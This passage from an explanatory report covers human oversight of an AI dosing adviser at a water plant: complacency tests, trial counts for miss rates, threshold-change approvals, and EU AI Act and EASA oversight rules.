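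Operators at the water plant could work a compressed shift in a simulator while handling the usual pumps and process alarms. Without that other work, the test would probably understate complacency. The designers would include unsound doses with and without an alert, false alerts, halts, and one failure in which the monitor stops but the green light stays on. The simulator would record whether each final dose was sound and how many minutes passed between a halt and the operator's first useful action, such as ordering a jar test.

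If operators respond to every planted breach, their true miss rate may still be above zero. With a miss rate of m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that still fits the result at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The exact numbers of trials are:

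| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A plant can run about 60 planted breaches with real operators, for example five each for 12 people. These count as 60 independent trials only if the operators are about equally good at catching breaches. At the extreme, if each person catches every breach or misses every one, the test has 12 independent trials, and a perfect score rules out only miss rates above 22 percent. The same limit applies to the planted monitor failure, which can be tested only once per operator because anyone fooled by it will look for it afterward.

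The formula also works for response times. If operators notice all 60 halts within five minutes, they would probably take longer on fewer than 5 percent of halts. This is more informative than an average, which can look fine even if one operator took 40 minutes.

Comparing two displays takes more trials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct doses from 80 to 90 percent, the plant needs about 200 decisions with each display. For a rise from 85 to 90 percent, it needs nearly 700. Both numbers would be smaller if the same operators used both displays.

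Even a perfect simulator score shows only best-case performance, because five breaches in an afternoon keep operators alert, while the plant may go weeks without an unsound dose. Unannounced halt drills on ordinary shifts would be more realistic. They are fairly safe, since a drill only hides sound advice and the pump stays where the operator set it. Deliberately showing an unsound dose on the live screen would be reckless.

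### Why an accurate monitor can make decisions worse

Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 doses during storms and 50 are unsound. The monitor catches 45 of them and wrongly halts 95 sound ones, so it is right about 900 of the 1,000 doses. The outcome then depends on what operators do:

| Arrangement | Unsound doses that reach the pump |
|---|---|
| No monitor, operators copy every dose | 50 |
| No monitor, operators check for themselves and catch 20 | 30 |
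| Monitor, operators get 20% of halted cases wrong | 33 |
| Monitor, operators get 38% of halted cases wrong | 58 |

With the monitor, five unsound doses pass under a green light. Operators also make errors on the 140 halted doses, which adds 28 errors at an error rate of 20 percent. The 38 percent rate comes from the deferred wildlife photos in the experiment by Bondi and colleagues.

Under the earlier rule for halts, withholding the dose helps operators who would otherwise always copy it only if they get fewer than 32 percent (45 of 140) of the halted cases wrong. The second and third rows show the harm complacency could do, since the monitor must then offset the errors that operators used to catch.

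Testing the monitor alone would give the same 90 percent accuracy for both rows that include a monitor. The simulator study therefore needs a group of operators who use the AI without a monitor, and preferably another group who work without any AI.

### Watching the logs in service

Once the monitor is live, the plant can track how often operators override its alerts. A high override rate can be reasonable, as in hospitals, so it is more useful to compare the rates for correct and false alerts. Operators who override 60 percent of false alerts and 5 percent of correct ones can tell them apart, while operators who override 60 percent of both are guessing. The plant will know which overridden alerts were correct only if it runs jar tests on some of them.

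Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, gives similar advice for clinical decision-support systems. Its guidance recommends checking that input data are complete and in the right format, and tracking changes in patients, workflows and accuracy. Health services should record differences between the AI's predictions and patient outcomes, report errors and misuse, and periodically test the AI on clinical data to find errors that are hard to see in routine use. More autonomous systems need more monitoring. The guidance also recommends regular security tests even when there are no known changes to the system, partly to detect unauthorized ones. It sets no alert thresholds, so hospitals still have to decide when a clinician should see a warning.

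### Who may change a threshold

After six months of false warnings, somebody at the plant will want a higher limit. The rules for changing it should depend on how long the change lasts and how well staff have tested the new value:

| Change | Who approves it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Switch between the dry-weather and storm limits | Operator | Staff have tested both limits |
| Tighten a limit for one shift | Shift supervisor | The old limit returns automatically |
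| Set a new permanent limit | Chemist and the manager responsible for water quality | Replay on a fixed test set, then a silent run |
| Turn a check off | Shift supervisor | The display shows it, and the check turns back on automatically |

The automatic return matters because the restriction on Guam's altitude warning was also supposed to be temporary. Helsedirektoratet recommends testing new versions of a model on a fixed test set, updated when necessary. A chemist can use the same set to compare an old limit with a new one fairly.

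The record of each change should include the old and new values, the reason, the model version, who requested and approved it, the replay results, and the date of the next review. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often treat an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence of a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and what happened when the AI behaved abnormally.

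### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A water plant that builds its own AI and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current rules on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

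- understand the system's capacities and limits and detect anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, particularly when it makes recommendations
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

A stop button on an advisory system may not produce a safe state. At the water plant, it would clear the panel but leave the pump at its last setting, which was an unsound 38 milligrams on the rainy morning. A safe state there has to include a way to get a different dose.

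The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

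Suspension under Article 26 is the organization's decision, unlike a halt by the monitor, so the plant should decide in advance what would prompt a suspension. In dry weather, an unsound dose under a green light should occur about once every eight months. Three in one month would be a strong reason to stop using the AI until someone finds the cause.

Deployers must also keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months, which is too short for judging a threshold. At nine unsound doses a year, the plant would log four or five in that time, and it would need more than three years to collect the 29 that could rule out a miss rate of 10 percent.

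### When the rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. They apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Neither the article containing this exemption nor its recital makes clear whether a new halt threshold is a significant change.

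Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, but the water plant's adviser is a borderline case. The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimization, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The plant could argue that a wrong dose recommendation has no effect until an operator acts on it. Experiments in which people followed wrong advice weaken that argument, so a cautious plant would plan to comply.

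### Aviation

In aviation, the Act applies mostly through the sector's own rules. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment extended the European Commission's duty to take the high-risk requirements into account when making aviation rules about AI safety components.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. Under it, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and end users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act. The validity flag on the helicopter weight estimator covers the range part of that monitoring. To warn pilots in time, the system would also need to give them a message they could act on. EASA describes the document as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, but may refer to it when approving a product.

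EASA is preparing binding rules. It published its proposal on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written to address the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026, which would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, place this work in a phase that runs to 2027 and also includes a third issue of the guidance.

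### What the law leaves open

Articles 14 and 26 don't specify the number of warning states, their colors, the alert thresholds or an acceptable rate of false alerts. They require that a person be able to stop the system, but not that a monitor halt it automatically. Designers can also choose whether advice resumes automatically or only after a manual reset, and Article 26 lets deployers organize their own staff and resources for oversight.

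Technical standards may fill some of these gaps, because a system that follows the EU's harmonized standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, has come out, and the rest are still in development.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and companies could justify their designs after the fact. A checklist is cheap, but an auditor can tick "there is a stop button" at a plant where nobody notices that the monitor has stopped working. Experiments with operators measure whether oversight works, but they cost far more, their results may not apply to other workplaces, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after an update or a change of staff.

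They suggest experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. For the water plant, a checklist is enough to confirm that the stop button exists, the logs go back far enough and each shift has a trained operator. A drill is needed to find out whether that operator would notice a halt at three in the morning.
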